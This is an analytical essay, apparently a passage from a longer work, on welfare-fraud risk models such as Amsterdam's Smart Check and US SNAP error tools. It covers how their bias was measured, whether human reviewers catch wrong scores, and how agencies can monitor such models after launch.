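Amsterdam took more care than most agencies before letting a model called Smart Check screen welfare applications. The fullest accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Both come from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

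In Amsterdam a caseworker reviews each new welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified, and less bias than caseworkers showed. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and to save €2.4 million a year.

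The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets analysts plot each input's contribution as a curve and see, for instance, how much a fourth address adds to the score. The inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold at 0.56. Since the model counted addresses, the woman in the refuge would have been an obvious hypothetical case to test. The journalists later made up an applicant to see how the model would score them.

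The city also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, members objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In their letter, they said that around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because it feared another scandal. But most of the council's objections concerned whether the city should profile applicants at all, which no accuracy test could have settled.

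### The first bias and the repair

The city then ran something close to a shadow test. The model scored applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and men 14 per cent more likely than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

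How large the gap looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

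The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. That measure is the product of two others:

share of the group wrongly flagged = share with nothing to investigate × chance that such a person is flagged

Among applicants with nothing to hide, the model flagged 25.9 per cent of the Dutch and 43.9 per cent of the others, so those who were not Dutch were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The city's measure multiplies these rates by 0.53 and 0.40 respectively, which reduces the gap to about 30 per cent. The second measure, by contrast, makes the model look harsher on the Dutch.

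The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' mistakes tended to be the opposite of the model's: they wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

To repair the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose staff judged 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50 cases judged worth investigating. Adjusting the remaining cases in the opposite direction keeps each group's overall total at 100. Facts that merely distinguish one group from the other are then less useful for predicting staff's judgments, so the algorithm is less likely to raise scores because of them. Amsterdam adjusted its data in these directions, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared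 on the 2021–22 applications.

Lighthouse found that the repair widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city says it had not examined parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing two large groups could leave a smaller one, such as migrant women, worse off. Even four yes-or-no traits produce 16 combinations, so small groups soon have so few people that a bias test can detect only large gaps.

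By spring 2023 the city was confident in its model, which had shown a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy in internal tests. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, but flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as under the old process. Women were now 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

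The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also disagree about whether a person screened the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center says that a person did, whereas Lighthouse says that the model had entirely replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A plan in the Algorithm Register could explain the disagreement. Under it, staff checked the applications that the model flagged and could refer others themselves. If the city followed this plan, a person was involved throughout, but nobody made an independent selection to compare with the model's. The claim that the model beat caseworkers would then rest on a comparison with different applications from an earlier period.

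### Why the bias reversed

The best-supported explanation is that the threshold was too low. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of people in ordinary work. A model fitted to such data tends to give everyone too high a score, so a threshold of 0.56 selects too many people. Lighthouse considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold. The low threshold explains the extra investigations, but not which groups they fell on.

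The reweighting may have contributed, since it raised scores for Western applicants and lowered them for others. But the same reweighted model had treated the groups almost equally on the earlier applications. The reweighting also does not easily explain the switch from men to women, because the city did not reweight by gender and, as Lighthouse notes, the gap against men remained after the reweighting.

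Something else must have differed between the two periods, or chance played a part. The mix of applicants may have changed, which could affect the city's measure because the share of a group wrongly flagged depends on how many of its members have nothing to investigate. Staff may also have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

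Whether the gender reversal was real or due to chance depends on how often the model was wrong overall. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. A relative gap of 22 per cent means that it wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of the women, or about 26 more people. A model with no gender bias would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in 13. If the model had wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance in only one pilot in 200. "Inconclusive" is therefore a defensible description of the gender result.

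De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. More data would have helped distinguish between these explanations, and the city could have collected it as it had the first time, without consequences for applicants. But the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

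Amnesty International regards fairness methods as a limited tool. Smart Check partly supports that view, since the city corrected one gap and then found others. However, the city stopped the project only because it kept testing after a favourable result. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, also points out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had just measured.

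### American states and food-stamp errors

American states have had less time to test. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helps people on low incomes buy food, and the federal government has historically paid for the benefits. Under a 2025 law, states will have to pay part of the cost if their payment error rates are too high. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that the charges begin in October 2027 and that nine states have already earned an exemption. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) gives the states' share as 5, 10 or 15 per cent and the national error rate as 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The rate includes both underpayments and overpayments, most of them unintentional, so it does not measure fraud.

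States and cities have responded by buying tools that work in different ways. Nevada's is a machine-learning profiling system. According to a press release from its vendor, SAS (2026), it gives benefit decisions monthly risk scores so that staff can first review those most likely to be wrong, and it will keep training on new data. Florida is probably buying something similar. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) quotes the state's requirement for a vendor that can analyse eligibility decisions "using machine learning" and correct those that are wrong. A risk score could meet that requirement, though the state doesn't specify one.

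Officials describe Michigan's tool as one that reads cases rather than ranking people. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool helps employees go through a case line by line before the state pays. New York City uses AI to find mismatched calculations before staff process a case, according to Stratman in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*. West Virginia has also bought a tool that flags possible problems, but Blake's description could fit either kind. The difference matters to claimants because staff can check a wage slip that a case-reading tool flags as not matching the application, whereas a risk score may reflect only a resemblance to past cases that contained errors. But a case-reading tool can also misread documents, and an unusual payslip or a letter in another language may be as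 unlike its training data as an unusual household is unlike a scoring model's.

The published results are too limited to judge any of these tools. SAS says that Nevada's caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months' results, but not how many cases they reviewed or what they would have found in the same number picked at random. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), an official reports 17,500 case reads in three months, and more than $150,000 in potential errors from about 1,500 reads. That is roughly $100 a read, but no one had yet established how many of the potential errors were real. Florida's error rate rose to 14.61 per cent, but that figure covers cases only up to May, and the state signed its contract on 11 September, so the rise doesn't support WLRN's suggestion that the state's effort has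 backfired.

Florida's requirement, as WLRN quotes it, lists what the vendor must be able to do, including finding the causes of errors and recommending improvements. It does not call for a test of how often the tool flags correct payments, or whose payments it wrongly flags. The state must send legislators its latest error rate every month, but that rate can change for many reasons. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that seven members of Congress complained that the public had heard little about safeguards. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked that state for evidence that its tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. Advocates interviewed for Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) saw little evidence of safeguards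 anywhere. Marketplace, summarizing an investigation by the news organisation Proof News, calls the states' systems "untested".

In 2024, the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, published a framework for responsible use of AI in nutrition benefits. USDA (2024) describes it as principles and an approach to supporting states, which is weaker than requiring a tool to pass a test.

Yet the states are better placed to test than Rotterdam or Amsterdam was. They already review a sample of SNAP cases to calculate their error rates, working out what each household should have received. These reviews are well suited to testing a model because nobody chose the cases by their scores, though SAS dismisses them as small samples that do little to reduce errors. A state could run a new tool on last year's sample and count the errors it found, the errors it missed and the correct payments it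 flagged. The count should include underpayments, which a tool built to save money might neglect. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* also advises states to watch for longer backlogs, later decisions and more denials over paperwork. The sample would not show these effects, so a state would have to try the tool in a few offices first.

### Passing a fairness test with the wrong sample

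Such tests assume that the agency is honest about its data. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, examine what happens when it is not. In their setting an auditor sees only a sample that the agency has picked, and calculates the disparate impact ratio:

ratio = lower group's selection rate / higher group's selection rate

A ratio of 1 means that the model selects both groups equally often, and a common pass mark is 0.8. Suppose a model flags 10 per cent of citizens and 16 per cent of non-citizens. The ratio is 10/16, or 0.625, so the model fails. The agency then gives the auditor records for 200 people from each group. A representative sample would contain about 20 flagged citizens and 32 flagged non-citizens, but the agency picks one with 22 and 26. The ratio rises to 0.85 and the model passes, although every record is genuine and the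 agency swapped only eight of the 400 people.

Lafargue and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem, in which the dishonest agency looks for a distribution of cases that reaches the pass mark while staying as close as possible to the real one. One of their two methods gives each record a new weight and uses those weights to draw the sample. Amsterdam's repair also used reweighting, but the city reweighted the training data to change the model, while the dishonest agency reweights the test data and leaves the model unchanged.

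A supervisory authority with access to all the data can check the sample. It draws many random samples of the same size, measures how far each one differs from the full data, and rejects the agency's sample if it differs more than 95 per cent of them do. This check works better on large samples. About one honest sample in seven would contain 26 or fewer flagged non-citizens out of 200, so a count that low would give the authority little reason for suspicion. With 1,000 people from each group, the agency would need to show about 130 flagged non-citizens instead of 160, and fewer than one honest sample in 100 would contain so few. An auditor who insists on a large sample, or draws it independently, makes this kind of cheating much harder.

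Journalists and claimants' councils rarely have access to the full data. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied false figures, though it saw no sign of this and the totals largely agreed with internal reports. Lighthouse was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own results, including the original split of cases between training and testing.

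## Can a caseworker notice that a score is wrong?

Testers can check only the situations they think of. For the rest, agencies rely on a person to look at each flagged case before they act on it, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems.

The logistic model gave the woman who moved between refuges eight times a 93 per cent chance of an overpayment. A caseworker who opens her file has to recognise that the model cannot judge her case and be able to act on that, for example by closing the check. If the file lists only the eight addresses, the caseworker knows only what the model used. But a caseworker who recognises one of the addresses as a refuge has an innocent explanation for the moves that was not in the model's inputs.

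A caseworker does not need to predict better than the model on average to notice that a score is wrong. Someone who would rank 1,000 ordinary claimants less accurately than a random forest may still understand why it matters that a claimant is living in a refuge. But most research measures how well people and models perform over many ordinary cases, so it provides less evidence about unusual ones.

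### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most direct evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether the county should investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a machine-learning model that scores each report from 1 to 20. A technical fault then made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff responded to these scores, which nobody could ethically have shown them on purpose.

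The tool estimates the chance that a child will later be placed outside the home and the chance of another report, and displays the highest score for any child in the family. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because of the fault, some database queries about a family wrongly returned zero. The researchers recalculated each score with the right inputs and compared it with the one staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

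The analysis excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, covering the months before and after the launch.

Staff clearly used the scores. They investigated about 45 per cent of all reports in both periods, but among reports that the model would label mandatory if given the right inputs, the rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Staff did not always follow the label, and they followed it less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that displayed it and 57 per cent of those that displayed it by mistake.

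Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The visits supported their judgment, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families. When a report should have had the mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

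The results were weaker for scores that were too high, which are the counterpart of wrongful flags. Staff investigated overrated families about as often as others with the same displayed score, except in the highest band. In that band they investigated overrated families less often, but more than half of the families with a mistaken label still had an investigation.

Besides the score, staff had the caller's account and could look up hundreds of facts in the county's records, which showed a family's history correctly even when the model's inputs did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score.

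Staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They may have judged the call and the records much as they used to, with the score as one more consideration. They seem to have missed the fault, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

In this study, a "wrong" score also means one that differs from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. The refuge woman's inputs are right, since she did move eight times, and the error lies in how the model uses that fact. The study did not test whether Allegheny's staff could spot that kind of error.

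A fraud investigator also usually has less information, because there may be no caller and the file may contain little more than the records the model has already scored. The fear of leaving a child in danger probably also gave Allegheny's staff a strong reason to question a low score, whereas the claimant in a fraud check needs someone to question a high one. Staff did correct scores in the top band, which is somewhat encouraging because fraud models select people from that band.

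### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Most other research is less encouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. The documents suggest that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have the authority to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise.

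One reason caseworkers may miss a wrong score is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. A caseworker might investigate a flagged claimant whose file already explains the discrepancy, or ignore an obvious problem because the system raised no alert. According to Green, the bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the system's advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

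People also reject good advice. American judges often detain defendants whom a risk tool recommends releasing, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In-Mind's research overview *Human oversight of AI* adds that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct results.

A large number of overrides therefore does not prove careful review, although some of the guidance in Green's survey warns that officials who nearly always agree with an algorithm are not really deciding. In the invented agency described earlier, the model flags 1,000 people, of whom 80 are committing fraud. Suppose one reviewer clears half of the 920 honest people and, by mistake, eight of the 80. That makes 468 overrides, and the hit rate among the remaining 532 people rises from 8 to 13.5 per cent. If another reviewer makes the same number of overrides but chooses people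 at random, the hit rate stays at about 8 per cent and some 37 frauds go unexamined.

Green also objects that the promise of human review makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame for their errors from managers to front-line staff. Austria's employment service has praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but has defended it against critics as only a "second opinion" that counsellors have to review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

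Green's argument about blame-shifting is strong, but the conclusion about reviewers is rather sweeping. Much of the evidence comes from courts, police work and laboratory tasks, and Green acknowledges that the Allegheny study found the contrary.

### Does a reviewer stop discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

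About a third of the professionals decided without seeing any grades. Another third saw grades from a random forest that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed the biased grades just as readily as the second group followed the fair ones.

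Neither group followed the grades closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is useful. The grades still affected their choices. Professionals who decided without grades favoured women, while those with the biased grades favoured men. With the fair grades, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained.

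EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first claim. The second needs care, because the biased model strongly favoured men and the professionals followed it only loosely, so they probably discriminated less against women than the model would have alone.

Earlier experiments, which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. With either source, though, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers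 repeated the test with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal and did not find this pattern. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

If welfare reviewers behave like the first participants, a caseworker might question a strange flag on a Dutch widow and accept the same flag on a Moroccan one. Human review would then correct the model's errors mainly for people who resemble the majority.

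### What a reviewer needs

The results differ partly because the reviewers had different information. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw exactly the facts that the biased model used, so they could only weigh those facts differently. Allegheny's staff could gather more information. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits could too, but they did not know why the model had selected an application.

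| | Allegheny hotline | Joint Research Centre experiment | Dutch childcare benefit checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts beyond the model's inputs | Caller's account and correct records | None beyond the biased model's inputs | Documents from applicants |
| Reviewer saw the score or grade | Yes | Yes, in the groups with a model | No |
| Cases that reached the reviewer | High and low scores | All pairs | Mostly high scores |

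Extra information helps only if someone has time to look for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automated advice when tasks were complex and time was short. If an office flags 1,000 people and a caseworker spends 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take one person about nine weeks. Twenty minutes may not be enough to discover that an address belongs to a refuge, especially if the refuge keeps its location confidential.

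A caseworker who finds the explanation also needs the authority to act on it. Social workers in Serbia have lost some of that authority to automation. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop reports with the mandatory label, but they still dropped about a third of them. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the benefits office applied the law so strictly that a caseworker who noticed that parents were honest would often still have been unable to protect them.

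Incentives can push reviewers towards the score as well. If a caseworker clears someone who later turns out to be cheating, the mistake can be traced to that caseworker, whereas investigating an innocent person may look like ordinary work. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer for their decisions. An agency could therefore ask caseworkers for written reasons when they open an investigation, not only when they decline to.

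It is harder to say whether reviewers should know that a model chose the case. A "high risk" label may make innocent details look suspicious. But without it, the caseworker may not realise that the number of moves caused the flag, and so may not ask about the moves. Showing the reasons for the flag may not solve this, as Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust advice more even when it was wrong.

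Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice has worked better in some experiments. A caseworker could read a file, write down whether it calls for a check, and only then see the score. For this to work in a fraud unit, the agency would have to mix in files the model did not flag, because otherwise the caseworker would know that every file had a high score.

Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people from the US Military Academy less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. The paper attributes this to training, but the two groups differ in other ways. It also warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. Practice alone may not be enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people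 did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Rare cases are especially hard to learn from. A caseworker might meet one refuge resident a year and never hear how the investigation ended. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained about a lack of feedback, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a model. A welfare office's guidance could list circumstances the model has no field for, such as living in a refuge, and tell staff whom to call.

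Green wants agencies to produce evidence that human review works before they adopt an algorithm. A welfare agency could test this by adding invented files to caseworkers' normal workload, some with misleadingly high scores and others with real signs of fraud, and counting how many of each kind the caseworkers clear.

### People whom no reviewer sees

Reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them. In the invented agency, a perfect reviewer would clear all 920 honest people on the list but would not find the 120 frauds that the model missed. The agency bears most of the loss from missed fraud, but when a model is used to allocate help, the loss falls on the people it misses.

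In the Catalan test, the random forest's fixed-budget threshold missed about two-thirds of the unemployment spells that lasted a year. If counsellors saw only the people above that threshold, nobody would review the rest. A proxy means test can likewise place a grandmother raising seven grandchildren just above the cut-off, and she may get neither a payment nor a visit from anyone who could see how many children live with her.

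Allegheny's staff could correct low scores because they received reports regardless of score. They investigated around 30 per cent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. If the county had passed on only high-scoring reports, they would never have heard about many of the families whose risk the fault had understated. Their best results therefore depended on seeing low-scoring cases, which most fraud-selection systems do not pass on to staff.

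A reviewer sees the people a model wrongly flags, but often only after the flag has begun to harm them. Amnesty International includes severe distress, stigma and delayed benefits among the harms of risk profiling, and all of these can begin before anyone decides whether the person did something wrong. In Britain, a civil servant decides on each flagged request for an advance, but the claimant waits for the money in the meantime.

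The woman in the refuge could face something worse than a delay. An investigator who doubts that she lives alone might contact her husband and, by asking a careless question, reveal which town she has moved to. Her husband would still know the town even if she were cleared a month later.

A caseworker could avoid this by reviewing her file before anyone makes contact. But at that stage the caseworker may have only the records the model has already scored, and the people who can explain the eight moves are the woman and the refuge staff.

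## What can monitoring after launch detect?

A caseworker who recognises a refuge address can prevent one unnecessary check. But if the model flags 40 refuge residents in a year across a dozen offices, each caseworker sees only a few and may take each for an isolated mistake. Someone has to combine the results from all the offices to find the pattern.

### Comparing new claimants with old ones

The fastest check compares incoming records with the training data, one field at a time. Banks have long used a measure called the population stability index for this. An analyst divides a field into bands, calculates the following for each band and adds up the results:

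(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change. Suppose the agency in the refuge example compares this year's claimants with its training data:

| Moves in the year | Training data | This year | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 62% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 0.000 |
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 0.005 |
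| 3 or more | 3% | 8% | 0.049 |

The total is 0.064, which counts as little change, even though the share of people with three or more moves has almost tripled. The last band also does not distinguish the woman with eight moves from people with three.

The index doesn't require outcome data, so it can reveal a sudden influx of welders in the week their car plant closes. It can't detect concept shift, such as when the shipyards stop hiring or the income limit rises, because that shows up only in outcomes. An alarm also doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since they may still be accurate for the new mix of claimants.

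### Declining to score

A system can also compare each new record with past cases and send unfamiliar ones to a person instead of scoring them. The simplest way is to measure the distance between records. The analyst divides each field by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its values vary, so that moves and euros are on a common scale. In the training data above, the standard deviation of moves is about 0.75. The woman is therefore more than six standard deviations from the nearest past claimant on that field alone.

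The system might measure the distance from each new record to the tenth-nearest past case. The analyst could set a limit on this distance that 1 per cent of held-back past cases would exceed. With 100,000 claimants a year, the system would send about 1,000 records to a person for review, and a sharp rise in that number would be a warning that the claimants had changed.

Denmark's isolation forest also measures how unusual a record is, but the authority uses the result as a reason to investigate, whereas here it is a reason to distrust the score. The difference disappears if staff treat "could not be scored" as suspicious, so the agency has to handle these cases the ordinary way, as it would handle everyone's without a model.

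Distance depends on which fields the analyst includes. In a record with 60 fields, one decisive difference can barely change the distance if the other 59 values are ordinary.

### A guarantee and its limits

An agency can use conformal prediction, a more formal method, to work out how often its system will be right. Suppose the agency holds back 999 past cases with known outcomes. For each case, an analyst calculates a "surprise", which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave a claimant a 9 per cent chance of an overpayment and there was one, the surprise is 0.91. The analyst sorts the 999 values and takes the 950th smallest as a limit.

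For a new claimant there are two possible answers, "overpayment" and "no overpayment". The system keeps each answer whose surprise would not exceed the limit. If it keeps both, it declines to choose and sends the case to a person. With the logistic model from the refuge example and the training data above, the limit is about 0.91, so the system keeps any answer with a probability of at least 9 per cent:

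| Moves in the year | Probability of an overpayment | Answers kept | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | No overpayment | The model |
| 1 to 3 | 9–29% | Both | A person |
| 8 | 93% | Overpayment | The model |

The method sends 30 per cent of ordinary claimants to a person but accepts the score of the one claimant about whom the past cases provide no information. This happens because it relies on the model's own probabilities, and the logistic model gives her a probability very close to 0 or 1. An agency that wants to catch unfamiliar cases as well as uncertain scores needs to check how far each claimant is from the past cases.

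The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones. The new case's surprise is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the system has kept the right answer.

The 95 per cent is an average over all claimants, so, like the accuracy figure from an ordinary test, it can hide complete failure on a small group. The argument also fails when new cases come from a different source. Suppose a change in the law makes payments correct for 4 per cent of claimants, but the system keeps only "overpayment" for those claimants. It is now wrong about all of them, and its overall success rate falls to about 91 per cent, while the analyst's calculation still gives 95.

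Newly decided cases can restore the guarantee, but the agency has to wait for them. If only the mix of claimants has changed, analysts can instead give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new claimants. This requires some old cases of each kind, which the agency lacks for an unforeseen case.

### Hit rates after a reform

When investigations finish, the agency can track the hit rate by group and month. This is a good way to catch concept shift among people the model flags. In the earlier example, the income limit rose and a decision tree went on flagging everyone in one income band until September. The first results under the new law would arrive in April and show that about ten of the 200 people flagged in January had an overpayment, instead of the expected 120. If the agency stopped flagging that band at the end of April, it would avoid 1,000 of the 1,800 needless investigations.

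The hit rate covers only people the model flags. In the constructed city, it stayed the same after investigators stopped visiting the south. Only a random control sample, in which cases are chosen for review by chance regardless of their score, would have included the people there who were receiving the wrong amount.

### What 500 random reviews can show

Suppose an agency reviews 500 randomly chosen claims a year and 3 per cent of all claims contain an error. It will find about 15. Chance alone makes the result vary, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

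√(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 0.0076

About 95 per cent of such samples give an estimate within roughly 1.5 percentage points (two standard errors) of the truth. A reviewer who finds 15 errors can therefore say only that the true rate is probably between 1.5 and 4.5 per cent. That is precise enough to show that a model with a hit rate of 8 per cent over 1,000 cases beats chance, but not to track small changes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 4 per cent, the agency would need about 5,300 reviews before the change and as many after it.

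Errors are much harder to detect in small groups. A group that makes up 2 per cent of claimants accounts for about ten of the 500 cases. If its true error rate is 3 per cent, there is a 74 per cent chance that the sample contains no errors from that group. Even if the rate is 10 per cent, the chance is still 35 per cent. Finding no errors in ten cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25 per cent.

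At ten cases a year, the agency would need 50 years to collect 500 from this group. It could instead sample 500 people from the group and weight the results, but it would have to repeat this for every small group of interest, and most of the extra reviews would burden honest people. It would also have to know that refuge residents were a distinct group, and suspect that the model treats them badly, before it thought to sample them.

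### Complaints and appeals

A complaint can supply information missing from the records. If a refuge worker writes that the agency has questioned five residents about their addresses, an analyst learns immediately which data field is causing the problem and why. Random reviews would not show this as clearly, however many were done. One well-explained complaint can justify testing the model on invented files that describe similar cases.

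Complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is. People complain if they know that something went wrong, understand the procedure and can wait for an answer, so complaints probably over-represent people with an adviser. A jobseeker who doesn't know that a model passed them over for training has no reason to complain.

Successful appeals should also change the hit rate. If investigators report fraud in 80 of 1,000 flagged cases and tribunals overturn 20 of those findings, the hit rate falls from 8 to 6 per cent. An agency that keeps the 20 as examples of fraud will train its next model on known errors. To correct the hit rate and the training data, it has to link each appeal to the score that started the case. In Britain, decisions on Universal Credit advances go through the ordinary appeal route, and there is "no distinct process for the model", according to the transparency record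 from the Department for Work and Pensions. The department could still link appeals to scores internally, but the record doesn't mention it.

### The British advances model

DWP runs a control sample for this model, mixing some requests scored as low-risk into the referrals that go to staff. Staff don't see the score and aren't told that the model made the referral. DWP also points out that it once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance. The model refers only some claimants, so most people are now spared a check.

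DWP's main evidence is that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk referrals as in a random sample, according to its fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025. The assessment says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could not be more than 2, because the high-risk half alone would make the sample's fraud rate at least half the rate among high-risk referrals. The figure makes sense if DWP sampled the same fraction of each group, or weighted the sample to represent all requests.

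On that reading, the published ratios also limit how much fraud the model can find. DWP doesn't publish how many requests it refers, but it reports that people aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. No group can have more than 100 per cent of its requests referred, so the rate for the younger group can't exceed about 2 per cent. The next-highest age group was 2.8 times as likely to be referred as the younger group, which puts the overall rate below 6 per cent. If the model selects at most 6 per cent of requests and does 2.9 times better than chance, it finds at most about a sixth of the fraud that the same staff would find by checking everyone.

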